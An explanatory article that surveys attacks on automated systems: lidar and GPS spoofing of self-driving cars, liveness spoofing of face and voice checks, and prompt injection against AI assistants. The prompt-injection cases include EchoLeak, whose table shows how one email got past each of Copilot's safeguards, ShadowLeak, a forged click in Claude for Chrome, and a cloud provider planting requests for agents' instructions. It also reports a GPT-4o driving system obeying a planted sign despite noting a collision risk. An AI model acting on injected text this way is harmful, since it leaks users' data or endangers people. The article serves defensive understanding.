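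Until recently, the attacks also worked only at short range, on targets that were stationary or moving at walking pace. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside device that uses an infrared camera to track a lidar and keep lasers aimed at it from 110 metres away. On a closed road, a person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards the device at up to 60 km/h while a pedestrian stood beside the lane. Against a newer lidar without fingerprinting, flooding hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. The researchers give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding the driver's reaction time.

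For lidars with fingerprinting, the researchers designed a stronger flood that uses some knowledge of the sensor's scan timing. At 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian every time at distances over 40 metres. The effect at long range is clear, because without an attack the software detected the pedestrian every time beyond 50 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, the attack had no measurable effect. The software missed the pedestrian 50% of the time under attack and 51% of the time without it.

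The team also attacked a small self-driving vehicle running Autoware, a widely used open-source system. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car. When the researchers projected a false wall instead, the vehicle stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. These runs were at 5 and 15 km/h and used an older lidar. No single test combined high speed, a newer sensor and a self-driving vehicle, though the separate results make it likely that the attack would work under those conditions.

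Sustaining such an attack on a public road would be harder. The device was expensive and could aim only from side to side, and the team tested it on a flat, straight road against a lidar whose height they knew. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) lists the need for precise aiming and continuous contact as a basic weakness of laser spoofing, and studies malware hidden inside the sensor as an alternative.

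Sato and colleagues think a car could easily detect the flooding, since the random points look distinctive, and should then slow down. That would help, but the car still couldn't identify what was in front of it. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that a flooded point cloud is close to random noise, with too little structure to recover the scene. It proposes working from the full light signal that the sensor receives, before the sensor reduces it to points.

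Cameras and radar might still see the pedestrian. Whether that prevents a crash depends on how the car combines data from its sensors, a step called sensor fusion. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on self-driving vehicles, traces how errors spread through the system. In its analysis, a hidden object leads to a collision when lidar dominates the fusion. The other sensors also have weaknesses. Sato and colleagues cite an attack on traffic-sign recognition that projects infrared laser light, so the attacker doesn't need to touch the sign.

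### Satellite navigation and sensor fusion

Satellite navigation also depends on timing. Each satellite broadcasts a signal containing the time, and a receiver works out its position from how long the signals took to arrive. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from. An attacker can transmit stronger imitations, and once the receiver locks on to them, the attacker controls the position it calculates.

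Researchers staged the sign and lidar attacks above, but people also fake satellite signals outside research. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian ships' systems in Russia from 2016 onwards. Researchers have also used fake signals against phones, drones, a yacht and a Tesla. The ship cases are evidence that faking satellite signals is practical and common, but not that anyone has used it to steer a self-driving car off a road.

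Many engineers expected sensor fusion to prevent that. A self-driving car typically combines GPS with motion sensors and with a lidar system that matches its surroundings to a stored map. The usual method is a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position from its motion and then corrects the prediction with each new reading. For a single coordinate,

$$\hat{x}=x+K(z-x),\qquad K=\frac{P}{P+R}$$

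where $x$ is the predicted position, $z$ the new reading and $\hat{x}$ the corrected estimate. $P$ is the filter's uncertainty about its own prediction and $R$ is the uncertainty of the reading, both as variances. The less certain the filter is, the more weight $K$ it gives to the reading. It also checks for outliers, and typically rejects a reading if $(z-x)^2/(P+R)$ is more than 3.841.

An attacker can benefit when the filter is uncertain, because uncertainty both loosens the check and gives more weight to any reading that passes. Suppose the typical GPS error is 20 centimetres. If the filter's own typical error is 5 centimetres, a false reading can be up to 40 centimetres off and still pass, moving the estimate by about 2.4 centimetres. If the filter's error grows to 20 centimetres, the check allows 55 centimetres and a single false reading can move the estimate by 28 centimetres, almost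 twelve times as far.

Shen and colleagues looked for this effect in the fusion software of Apollo, the self-driving system made by the Chinese company Baidu. They first searched for the worst possible sequence of false GPS readings over ten seconds. On simulated data without sensor noise, the false readings never moved the position estimate by more than 7.6 centimetres, because the lidar kept correcting it. On a recording from a real drive, most attempts also failed, but the error grew beyond two metres in 14% of the ten-second periods. A car would leave a local road with an error of about 0.9 metres and reach the opposite lane with one of 2.4 metres.

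In those periods, the lidar's position readings happened to be less certain than usual, so the filter relied more on GPS, and the false GPS readings pulled its estimate away from the truth. Eventually the correct lidar readings were so far from the estimate that the outlier check rejected them, which left the attacker's signal in control. Shen and colleagues call this the "take-over effect".

An attacker can test indirectly whether the filter is uncertain. In an attack designed by Shen and colleagues, a following car sends GPS signals with a small, steady error and watches the victim. If the victim drifts towards the lane line, its filter has probably become uncertain, and the attacker quickly increases the error. Within two minutes, the attack shifted the position estimate far enough for the car to leave the road in at least 97% of attempts on each of six recordings, and far enough for it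 to enter the opposite lane in at least 91%. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. On the Apollo recording, attacks using random errors succeeded only 3.7% and 0.2% of the time, respectively.

Those rates come from replayed recordings, and no real car left the road. They also use the attack settings that worked best for each recording. When the researchers chose the settings beforehand, with up to half a day of preparation, success fell to 84% and 81%. Five of the six recordings lacked the map the lidar needs, so the researchers gave the filter perfect lidar positions, which should have made the attack harder. Apollo was the only production-grade fusion system they could obtain, and its software may have changed since 2020.

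Fusion failed here because its designers built it to handle accidental errors, such as those that occur when a bridge blocks a GPS signal. An attacker can wait until the lidar is uncertain and then increase the GPS error at the most damaging rate. The outlier check also compares each reading with the filter's own estimate, so once that estimate is wrong, the check can reject the correct readings that would fix it.

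Attackers can also falsify the lidar readings that should correct a false GPS position. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) uses lasers to mislead systems that work out a vehicle's position by matching successive lidar scans. Earlier attacks often failed in cities and indoors, where there are many real features to match. The new attack succeeds more often because the false points it adds to the scans change over time in a way that suits the matching method. The paper also proposes a defence that compares the lidar result with readings from the vehicle's inertial sensors, which measure its movement without relying on outside light or radio signals.

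### Written signs as commands

Some experimental vehicles and drones now use a vision-language model to decide what to do. Engineers hope such a model will cope better with situations that were rare or absent in its training. But the model can also read, so an attacker can put up a sign with instructions for it. This is a physical form of indirect prompt injection. Unlike the pattern on Eykholt's stop sign, the attack is plain text that any passer-by can read.

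In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) developed a method for designing misleading signs that searches for the most effective wording, then for the best colours and, in some cases, placement. They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download. In one task, a drone making an emergency landing had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. GPT-4o chose the crowded roof in 73% of images when it had a sign on it, and in none without the sign. In another task, a police drone was looking for a particular patrol car, and lettering on an ordinary car made both models accept it as the target about 92% of the time. A driving system based on GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen command in 82% of images. The rates for GPT-4o were almost the same on images that the researchers hadn't used to design the signs.

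The researchers also printed signs and tested them against a small robot car with another vehicle blocking its way. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to continue in 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a sign on the vehicle in front and 93% with a sign beside the route. InternVL was harder to fool. Its rate was 17% without a sign, 54% with one on the vehicle and 42% with one beside the route. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is more vulnerable because it reads better.

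In one of its written explanations, GPT-4o identified the vehicle ahead and mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but concluded that it was safe to go because the sign indicated so. A driving model can't ignore written instructions, because it has to obey real road signs.

A sign often fails to fool the system unless both its wording and its colours are well chosen. In one street scene, the driving system correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go, but it obeyed the same word in different colours. In the landing task, well-chosen wording in black and white fooled GPT-4o 26% of the time, and choosing the colours as well raised that to 73%. Poorly chosen words worked only 6% of the time, even in the best colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the researchers' examples, and using another language could make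 an attack less obvious to people nearby.

The attacker in these tests knew the developers' instructions to the model and could try out signs on it beforehand. The success rates measure wrong decisions about camera images, not crashes, and a vehicle with a separate emergency brake might still stop. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

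## Can an impostor get past face and voice recognition?

An attacker trying to fool a car's camera can usually change only the scene in front of it. But when a bank opens accounts online, the applicant, who may be an impostor, supplies the camera. An impostor at home can adjust the lighting, retry after a failure, or replace the camera with a program that supplies fake video.

A face check starts with a selfie. A neural network turns the picture into a template, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and its developers have trained it to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. The system compares the new template $a$ with a reference template $b$, often made from a passport photo, and calculates a similarity score. A common choice is

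$$s=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The system accepts the applicant if $s$ is above a threshold chosen by its operator. Voice checks do the same with recordings.

The score measures resemblance, so a sharp photograph of the victim scores high. A more accurate matcher doesn't solve this problem, because it will accept the photograph more reliably. Many remote checks therefore add a second program that estimates whether a live person is present. The term in standards is presentation attack detection, though vendors often call it "liveness detection".

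### Fakes in front of the camera and behind it

In a presentation attack, the attacker presents a fake to the sensor, such as a printed photo, a video on a tablet, a silicone mask or a voice recording. The attacker usually wants to pass as someone else, though a person on a watchlist may only want to avoid recognition.

In an injection attack, the impostor inserts a false video or audio stream behind the sensor. One way is to install a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera, and feed it a prepared video or a live deepfake. The impostor doesn't hold a photo or screen up to a physical camera, so the check has no paper texture or tablet edge to detect. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) points out that an app on a personal device can't easily tell a virtual camera from a physical one.

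Some checks require the applicant to blink or turn their head, which defeats a printed photo. Face-changing software can copy the attacker's own movements onto the victim's face, so it may pass these checks. Spanish police arrested a man who allegedly used such software in live video checks, making 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people and obtain digital certificates in their names. He also allegedly built a lighting rig to imitate the security features of genuine identity documents. The software failed for a moment and showed his real face, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). The attempts are alleged, and a person rather than a machine may have been checking the video, so the case is weak evidence that such software can fool a machine.

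### Trading one error for another

The international standard for testing these detectors, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as attacks. Both rates measure only the detector. A fake that gets past it must still match the victim's template, so APCER can overstate an impostor's chance of passing the whole check.

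Suppose a detector gives each selfie a score from 0 to 100, where higher means more likely to be fake. Genuine selfies average 30 and fakes average 60, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If the system rejects every selfie that scores above a threshold $t$, then

$$\text{BPCER}=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-30}{10}\right),\qquad \text{APCER}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-60}{10}\right)$$

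where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its mean. For 10,000 genuine applicants and 100 impostors, this gives:

| Threshold | BPCER | APCER | Genuine applicants rejected | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 228 | 16 |
| 45 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 668 | 7 |
| 40 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 1,587 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 stops 14 more impostors but also rejects about 1,360 more genuine people. Even at 50, most of the people the system rejects are genuine, because genuine people far outnumber impostors.

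At a threshold of 45, the two error rates are the same. Researchers call this shared rate the equal error rate and often use it to compare detectors, but it can be a misleading guide to how a detector will perform in use. A bank willing to reject only 1% of its genuine customers would have to raise the threshold to about 53, which would let a quarter of the fakes through. To reduce both errors at once, the bank needs a detector that separates the two groups better. If fakes averaged 70 instead of 60, a threshold of 50 would reduce both rates to 2.3%.

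### NIST's test of face software

In early 2023, NIST invited developers to submit software that looks for fakes in ordinary colour images. It received 82 algorithms from 45 developers and tested them on about 20,000 images and videos of attacks and 21,000 of genuine faces. The attacks fell into nine types, all publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them. NIST did not release the images, and afterwards named only the types that several developers could detect well.

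Ngan and colleagues fixed one error at 1% and measured the other. These are the best results on still images for attackers posing as someone else:

| Type of fake | Attacks missed when 1% of genuine images are flagged | Genuine images flagged when 1% of attacks are missed |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, with the edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
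| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 7% | 6.9% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 13% | 20% |

Different algorithms did best on different fakes, so no single product achieved all of these results. Most of the 82 did much worse, and only a small percentage were notably good at detecting attacks. The perfect score on silicone masks is based on only 207 images, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 1.4%, or higher if many of the images show the same masks.

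The results for photos and screens suggest that some of the software relied on the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it. These were usually visible in the easier version of the test. When NIST zoomed in to remove them, error rates rose for every algorithm, in some cases by a lot. An impostor can get the same effect by holding the screen closer to the camera.

Attackers who only wanted to avoid recognition were harder to catch. At the setting that flags 1% of genuine images, the best algorithm missed 62% of Type 4 attacks. Adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms worked better than the best single algorithm against every type of impersonation, which suggests that the algorithms made different mistakes.

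These figures are out of date, and they exclude injected video, special sensors and checks that ask the user to move. The US Department of Homeland Security has also tested face liveness software, in an evaluation called RIVTD Track 3. Facephi, a vendor that took part, calls its own score "outstanding", but that description can't show how products compare. Voice researchers have published more recent comparisons.

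### Cloned voices that detectors have not met

Voice-cloning software can now imitate a person from a few seconds of recorded speech. ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that began in 2015, tests whether detectors can tell such speech from real speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) analyses the latest edition, which drew 53 teams.

The organisers built it from recordings of almost 2,000 people reading audiobooks on their own equipment. None of the 16 attack methods in the final test appeared in the training data they supplied. Seven of them also used adversarial changes to the sound, the audio equivalent of the altered pictures described earlier, to mislead the detector, the speaker check or both. One track allowed teams to start from large models already trained on other speech, which greatly improved the results.

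After the challenge, four of the top five teams in that track tested their systems on five other collections of real and fake speech. Their equal error rates were between 10% and 27%, with one exception at 6.9%, compared with 3.3% to 4.3% on a sample from ASVspoof 5. Four of the five collections came from earlier ASVspoof challenges, so better cloning can't be the only reason for the higher error rates.

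The detectors performed fairly well on the unfamiliar cloning methods in the test, but much worse when the speakers, recording conditions and audio processing also changed. Training on more varied data helped only partly. When the organisers trained another detector on different combinations of three ASVspoof training sets and tested it on 14 collections, its average error rate never fell below 11%.

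A new way of producing speech can cause even larger failures. Some voice generators now use neural codecs, which are networks that compress speech and then reconstruct it. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) reports that two detectors' error rates rose from 8–9% on ASVspoof 5 to 39–43% on a collection built around these codecs, when guessing would give 50%. Training the detectors on the new kind of speech instead reduced those rates to 19–20%, but they then did worse than guessing on ASVspoof 5.

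Genuine calls may also pass through such a codec, which leaves similar traces in a real voice. A detector that has learned to treat those traces as signs of a fake will reject genuine callers. Wang and colleagues report that, for this reason, some participants in the challenge questioned what should count as spoofed speech.

By late 2026, scores on ASVspoof 5 had improved enormously. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) describes a detector whose error rate is less than an eighteenth of the best rate in the challenge, and lists four other commercial detectors with error rates between 0.38% and 0.79%. The challenge entrants hadn't seen the attacks in advance, but developers can now obtain and study the whole test set. Excellent scores on it are good evidence that software can detect these 16 attack methods, but much weaker evidence that it can detect new ones.

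A single detector's error rate can also vary widely between attack methods. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports an overall error rate of 3.6% on ASVspoof 5, with rates for individual attacks ranging from 0.5% to 7.7%. An attacker who can find out which method works best will use it, so 7.7% is the more relevant figure.

These are all equal error rates, for which researchers choose the threshold after seeing the correct answers, whereas a bank has to choose it beforehand. In the open track of ASVspoof 5, the system that best separated real from fake speech did no better than giving every recording the same label when it used the threshold the organisers had set in advance. Its scores were on the wrong scale, and a simple conversion fixed most of the problem.

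### Forty-seven bank accounts

A Dutch case shows that criminals have fooled a large bank's face check. ABN AMRO asks people who open an account to submit a photo of their identity document and then take a selfie. A court heard that a man used doctored images of his own face to get past the face recognition software (DutchNews.nl, *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, 2026). He took some victims' identity documents from social media, and other victims sent him theirs after answering an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam.

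The software was therefore comparing two images that the impostor had supplied. An impostor can submit a doctored selfie to such a check by holding a screen up to the camera or by using a virtual camera.

In June 2026, the Amsterdam court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. It counted 47 accounts, all opened in 2025, according to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). The scheme lasted months, and criminals used some of the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller poses as bank staff and persuades people to move their money, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026).

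The 47 successes don't give an attack success rate without the number of failed attempts. But they show that one person could repeatedly fool a working system, which laboratory error rates cannot show.

### Requirements for injected video

A detector can pass every test that uses fakes held up to a camera and still accept an injected video. NIST addressed this in the July 2025 revision of its digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4. The volume on verifying applicants' identities, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), sets technical requirements for three levels of assurance.

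At the second level, some organisations check applicants remotely from submitted material, without a live session. They must use presentation attack detection and also analyse the images or video for signs of AI generation, according to a summary by iProov (2025), a company that sells face checks. It adds that NIST now requires organisations to be able to detect a replaced video stream, and that very few products can do so. iProov has a commercial interest in saying this, but detecting a replaced stream is different from detecting AI generation, because looking for signs of AI generation won't catch an injected recording of the actual victim.

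The European standards body CEN has a technical specification on detecting injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, and ISO has been working on an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. As with masks and photos, common tests matter because a buyer can't compare two products if each vendor invents its own attacks.

### What common tests have achieved

Common tests in this field give buyers results they can compare, which the jailbreak studies described earlier often lack. NIST ran every algorithm on the same fakes and reported the share each one missed at the same false alarm rate. If false alarms were left out, a vendor could truthfully advertise a detector that catches every fake because it rejects everyone. Separate results for each type of fake also revealed weaknesses that an average would have hidden.

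Certified laboratories can extend this to individual products, so buyers don't have to trust the vendor's own test. But a certificate covers only the fakes that the laboratory tried. Impostors can keep inventing others, and the voice results suggest that a detector may fail badly against them. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes a complete voice check that had an error rate of 2.1% on the collection it was trained on but did much worse on ASVspoof 5. A certificate based only on the first collection would have been accurate but of little use against other attacks.

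Testers can keep some attacks secret so that developers don't build defences against a known list. NIST withheld details of the fakes that most software missed, which also avoided telling criminals what to use. But a bank reading the results can't tell whether Type 4 is an expensive laboratory mask or something an impostor could make at home.

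## How can text in an email or web page take over an AI assistant?

Fooling an AI assistant can do more damage than fooling a bank's face check. The face check can only accept or reject an applicant, while many assistants also take actions. Companies turn language models into agents by connecting them to mailboxes, calendars, browsers and payment accounts, and an agent may read text from strangers all day.

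Suppose an accountant asks her AI assistant to summarise the morning's email and deal with anything simple. To build the model's input, the program that runs the model starts with the developer's standing instructions, which describe the assistant's job and tools, then adds the accountant's request and her ten newest emails. In one of those emails, below some ordinary remarks about a delivery, a stranger asks whoever handles the mailbox to send the latest supplier invoices to an outside address for an audit.

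The program joins all this text end to end and divides it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. If $d$ is the developer's instructions, $u$ the user's request and $r$ the retrieved emails, the model receives the single sequence

$$s=d\,\Vert\,u\,\Vert\,r$$

where $\Vert$ means "followed by". It then produces a response one token at a time, picking each token $t_{k+1}$ according to the probabilities

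$$P(t_{k+1}\mid s,\,t_1,\dots,t_k)$$

This expression doesn't record who wrote which part of $s$. Developers put markers around outside content and train models to ignore commands inside it. But the markers are more tokens in the same sequence, and the training only makes some responses less likely.

The model can respond with text for the accountant or with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that the surrounding program carries out. If the model treats the stranger's sentence as part of its job, it produces one call to find the invoices and another to email them. The program checks that each call has the right format and that the accountant's account is allowed to send email. Both checks pass, so the program emails the invoices to the stranger, and the summary on the accountant's screen may not mention this.

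This is an indirect prompt injection. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives some protection against jailbreaks, but forwarding an invoice is a routine task, and this request is a problem only because it came from an attacker.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking can overlap. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, treat jailbreaking as one possible goal of prompt injection, alongside stealing data and misusing tools. They also point out that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that can change a database.

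### From a translation trick to Bing Chat

The first well-known examples were direct attacks. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained a command to print something else, even when the instructions warned that the text might contain such tricks. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" and explained that it mattered because developers were already building products by pasting a stranger's text onto the end of their own instructions.

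Within days, strangers were doing this to a recruitment company's Twitter bot, and one got it to threaten to overthrow the president.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. The researchers put instructions on a web page in text that visitors couldn't see. When a user opened the page beside Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read it, the hidden text changed the chatbot's behaviour. They also found that an attacker might not need to script each step, because a model given only a goal could generate some of the persuasion itself. The systems they tested are no longer current, but the paper also describes an attack on an assistant that can read a person's email and send messages, and many assistants can now do both.

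### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor types as a name directly into a query. A visitor who types a quotation mark in the right place can end the name early, and the database then runs the rest of the input as a command.

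Programmers have a reliable cure, the parameterised query:

`select * from users where username = ?`

The website sends this line and the visitor's input separately. The database works out what to do from the line alone, then looks for a username that matches the input. By design, nothing an attacker enters can become a command, so nobody has to search for the worst input.

Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not prompt injection. He hoped for a similar fix for language models, with one channel for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model already had separate fields for the two, but attacks placed in the data field still worked. By April 2023, he thought such a fix was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models.

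The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar diagnosis in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a similar fix. Engineers can enforce the separation between instructions and data in a database because it handles them differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has.

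That conclusion seems right, though the argument for it is slightly incomplete. A model that predicts the next token can still learn to treat marked text differently, and David C accepts that training and marking make attacks harder. But unlike a parameterised query, what a model has learned comes with no guarantee for inputs that nobody has tried.

The assistant's job also makes separation difficult. A customer's name never needs to change what the database does, but the accountant wants her assistant to act on what her emails contain, for example by moving a meeting when a supplier asks for a later time. A rule against acting on any request in an email would stop the attack, but it would also make the assistant much less useful. The assistant has to tell which requests she would approve of, when all of them are written in ordinary sentences. Driving models have the same difficulty with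 road signs.

### An inherently confusable deputy

David C prefers to compare prompt injection with another old problem, the confused deputy. In the usual example, a compiler, which turns source code into runnable programs, has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name. The compiler then uses its own permission to overwrite the bills, which the user had no right to do.

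This comparison fits the invoice theft better than SQL injection does. The stranger can't access the accountant's files, but the assistant can, and the stranger's email gets the assistant to use that access. The comparison also draws attention to how much authority the assistant has, which the SQL comparison leaves out.

But the classical problem can be solved, because the operating system records which user started the compiler and can check that user's permissions before it allows the write. The assistant's program can likewise verify that the accountant is logged in and is allowed to send invoices, but it can't determine whether a particular tool call resulted from her request or from the stranger's email, because the model produced the call from both. For this reason, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

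He also writes that the risk "can't be mitigated", which is too strong if taken literally, since he recommends ways to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of an attack. The deputy includes the ordinary software around the model, which can still refuse certain tool calls however confused the model is. Google's security team takes a similar view. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that engineers don't "solve" this problem and then leave it behind.

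### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a major product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of a company that sells AI security products, found that an outsider could steal information from Copilot by sending one email.

The email first had to reach the model. Copilot retrieves only material that seems relevant to a question, and the attacker can't know what an employee will ask. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the team wrote a long email with sections on common office topics, such as leave and training new staff, and repeated the instructions in each. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't give a success rate.

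When it did, the model's input contained the attacker's text alongside the company's own documents. The instructions were to pick out the most sensitive information there and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. Anyone who opened that address would deliver the information to the attacker. Microsoft had several safeguards against this, and the researchers found a way past each:

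| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for prompt injections in incoming text | The email never mentioned AI, and its instructions seemed to be for the human recipient |
| A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers | The link used a less common notation that the filter missed |
| The user's own caution about clicking links | The address was that of an image, which a browser loads without a click |
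| A browser rule that allows images only from approved sites | One approved site was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request |
| References to the documents behind an answer | The email asked the reader never to refer to it, for compliance reasons |

The attack was "zero-click" in that the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, but they did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) makes the modest assumption that the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally in normal work. The attack could reach only what was in the model's input at that moment, such as the conversation and the retrieved files, and not everything the company had stored.

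Aim Labs reported the flaw, known as EchoLeak, in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published details on 11 June. The attack was demonstrated on a real product, but Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft scored its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

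Sources also disagree about how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known prompt injection that could extract data from a production AI system. Willison (2025) calls it an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at malicious material or were tightly limited in what they could leak. On that reading, the attack was new in how little the victim had to do.

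The chain also shows how layers of defence can protect less than expected. The Aim Labs researchers studied each safeguard in turn until they found a gap, and then one email could exploit every gap. Five independent safeguards that each stopped nine attacks in ten would let through only one in 100,000, but that calculation assumes attackers who try once at random. Still, most of the gaps were in ordinary web software, and closing the right one would have stopped this attack even with the model still fooled.

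A similar attack called ShadowLeak targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains, the request to that address came from the service's computers, not the user's, so an employer monitoring its own computers and browsers might see nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, OpenAI fixed it in early August, and no victims are publicly known.

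### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Some attacks on AI agents work without fooling the model. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, lets its model, Claude, read pages and act in a user's accounts. In July 2026, the company Manifold Security published a way for another extension in the same browser to make Claude start working (The Hacker News, 2026).

Claude's extension waits for the user to click a button on the claude.ai website and then starts one of nine fixed tasks, which include going through the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. Browsers mark each click as real or generated by a program. Claude's extension never checked the mark, so another extension could create the button, choose a task and generate the click with six lines of code. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* (2026) reports that Manifold's researcher thought one more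 line of code would fix the flaw.

The attack works only if the victim has installed a malicious extension that can run code on claude.ai, and the attacker can choose only among the nine tasks. By default, the user must also approve the task before Claude reads anything. Users who had switched on "Act without asking" did not have this protection, and Manifold raised its severity score for them from 7.7 to 9.6. Its demonstration showed that the extension accepted a fake click, but did not show an attacker stealing anyone's email.

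The attacker forges a click, which the extension takes as the user's decision, and the task then starts with Anthropic's own prompt. Manifold classed the flaw as indirect prompt injection, but that label doesn't fit well because the attacker writes no text for the model. The flaw worked the same way with all three Claude models that Manifold tried, and even a model that could recognise every malicious email would still have started the task. This is a classic confused deputy problem, and the standard fix is to check who is making the request.

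A known fix helps only if someone applies it. Anthropic had already partly fixed an earlier vulnerability, ClaudeBleed, that let other extensions give Claude any instructions, and the list of nine tasks was part of that fix. Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the broader problem. Eight versions later the code hadn't changed, which The Hacker News confirmed by unpacking the extension, and there was still no patch on 14 July. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts the forged click among four attacks on agents that researchers published within about ten days, one of which used poisoned memory.

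### A genuine server with illegitimate instructions

Checking who is asking may address the forged click, but it isn't enough to prevent prompt injection in general, as a case from December 2026 shows. A developer was using an AI agent to manage his account with Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of rented computing, through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some of his queries returned 7,153 bytes of English text written for an AI agent instead of normal answers, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

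The text was a request, worded as a technical requirement, for the agent to send back the developer's login name and email address, the location of his code, and the agent's own task, instructions and tools. None of this information was necessary for his queries.

He suspected tampering, so he repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, the digital proof that a connection leads to the domain it claims to. The certificate was valid, and the text appeared only when a request carried the exact identifying string of Alibaba's tool. Both results suggested that the text came from the service itself. These were one person's tests, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the result, but Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the prompts.

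The company described the prompts as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and said it would stop using prompts for this purpose. That doesn't fully explain why a single request could produce one. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the data, and the company hasn't said whether it received any.

The certificate proved who sent the text, and the developer already trusted that sender to run his servers. An agent should believe Alibaba Cloud about whether a server is running, but that doesn't entitle the company to see the agent's private instructions. Security engineers call checking who sent a message authentication, and deciding what the sender is allowed to do or see authorisation. A model that gives more weight to text from verified senders would be easier to fool in a case like this, or when an email comes from a colleague's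 stolen account.

### What criminals have tried

Researchers developed EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the forged click. To see what others were doing, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month, and published the results in April 2026. It looked for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most early matches were articles about prompt injection.

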